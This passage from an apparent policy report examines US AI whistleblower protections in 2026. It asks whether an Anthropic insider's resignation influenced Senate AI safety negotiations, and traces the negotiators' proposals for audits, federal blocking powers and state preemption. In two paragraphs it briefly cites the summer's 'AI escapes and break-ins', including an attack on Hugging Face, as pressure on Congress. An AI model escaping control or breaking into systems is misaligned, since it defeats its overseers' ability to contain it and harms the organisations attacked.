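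A broad law might also protect people who simply disagree with a decision. Engineers argue about risk all the time, and managers need to be able to overrule them and occasionally dismiss one for unrelated reasons. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. Under that rule, an employee who expects to lose her job could file a report to protect herself.

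Sayidali and colleagues describe a case in which either side could be right. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Unless the law presumes retaliation, she may never be able to prove it. The proposed presumption would move the burden of proof to the company, even if its reason was genuine. It is rebuttable, so an employer with good records could still win.

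Courts and agencies can also interpret an already narrow law more narrowly. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. They later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010. Outside evaluators of AI models could face a similar dispute over who employs them, and Congress might take just as long to fix it.

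### Whether Coxon moved Congress

*The News International* made the boldest claim about the effect of Coxon's posts. Its article *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) said on 12 September that the resignation had brought three senators "onto the same piece of legislation". They were Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and the Republican leader, John Thune.

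Klobuchar and Thune were already working together on a bill on AI risks 40 days before Coxon resigned. On 30 July, at a hearing that dealt partly with AI cyber threats to communication networks, Klobuchar said that they would advance the bill "immediately" after the August recess, according to Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*. A separate House draft by Obernolte and Trahan was even older. Roll Call reported on it on 4 June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

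Claims about the bill grew stronger as other writers repeated them. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described a bill already in the works and wrote that Coxon's warning had jolted some lawmakers. Citing her article, LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that the resignation had "motivated largely" the bill, although in his headline he attributed Congress's focus on AI to cyberattacks. *The News International* then called Cruz a co-sponsor, although nobody had introduced a bill.

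Congress did hear Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI, although *The News International* also claimed that it had ignored earlier insiders, including him. Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the Senate in 2024 that the team's leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed, which was Leike's complaint. Congress passed no law in response. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists selected AI bills, showed only one enacted by 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

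Coxon more plausibly affected the timing of a different proposal. Huamani reported that the day after Coxon's posts, Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders told his followers that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", which is milder than Coxon's wording. But his remedy was much stronger than the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon had said might be needed. Sanders had called for AI regulation before, so the posts probably influenced the timing of his announcement more than the idea behind it.

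Congress also had other reasons to act in those weeks, mainly the summer's AI escapes and break-ins. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face for a planned Senate investigation, which would have made sense even if Coxon had never resigned. On 9 September OpenAI itself emailed congressional offices asking for safety legislation. The incidents explain why Klobuchar and Thune had a bill in mind in July. Coxon's posts may have led reporters to ask about the bill daily in September and made some senators more willing to negotiate.

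The negotiators' discussions had little to do with his requests. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, that the commerce secretary might be given the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and to send in government auditors. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block an unsafe model. Rozen mentions neither a pause nor whistleblower protection. Stan's (2026) headline, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, made these options sound like a finished bill.

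The attention did not produce an agreement. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that by 11 September negotiators disagreed about how far to go. On 14 September Donald Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a new law. The next day Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. They had been promoting a joint framework since before the 2024 hearing.

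By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, published her own framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Like Grassley's bill, any proposal will have to start again if it has not passed by 3 January 2027.

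Advocates had also come to give protection for insiders a lower priority. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute urged Senate leaders on 16 September to respond strongly to the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". The coalition's minimum demands were binding standards, independent audits and respect for state laws. It mentioned whistleblower protection only at the end, among other measures that it said deserved attention.

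Rozen's sources said that part of the Senate measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, and the House draft would override state laws for three years. SB 53 is a state law, but whether either proposal would apply to its employment provisions depends on the final wording. If one did, and Congress had not passed Grassley's bill, safety staff in California would have less protection than they had when Coxon resigned.
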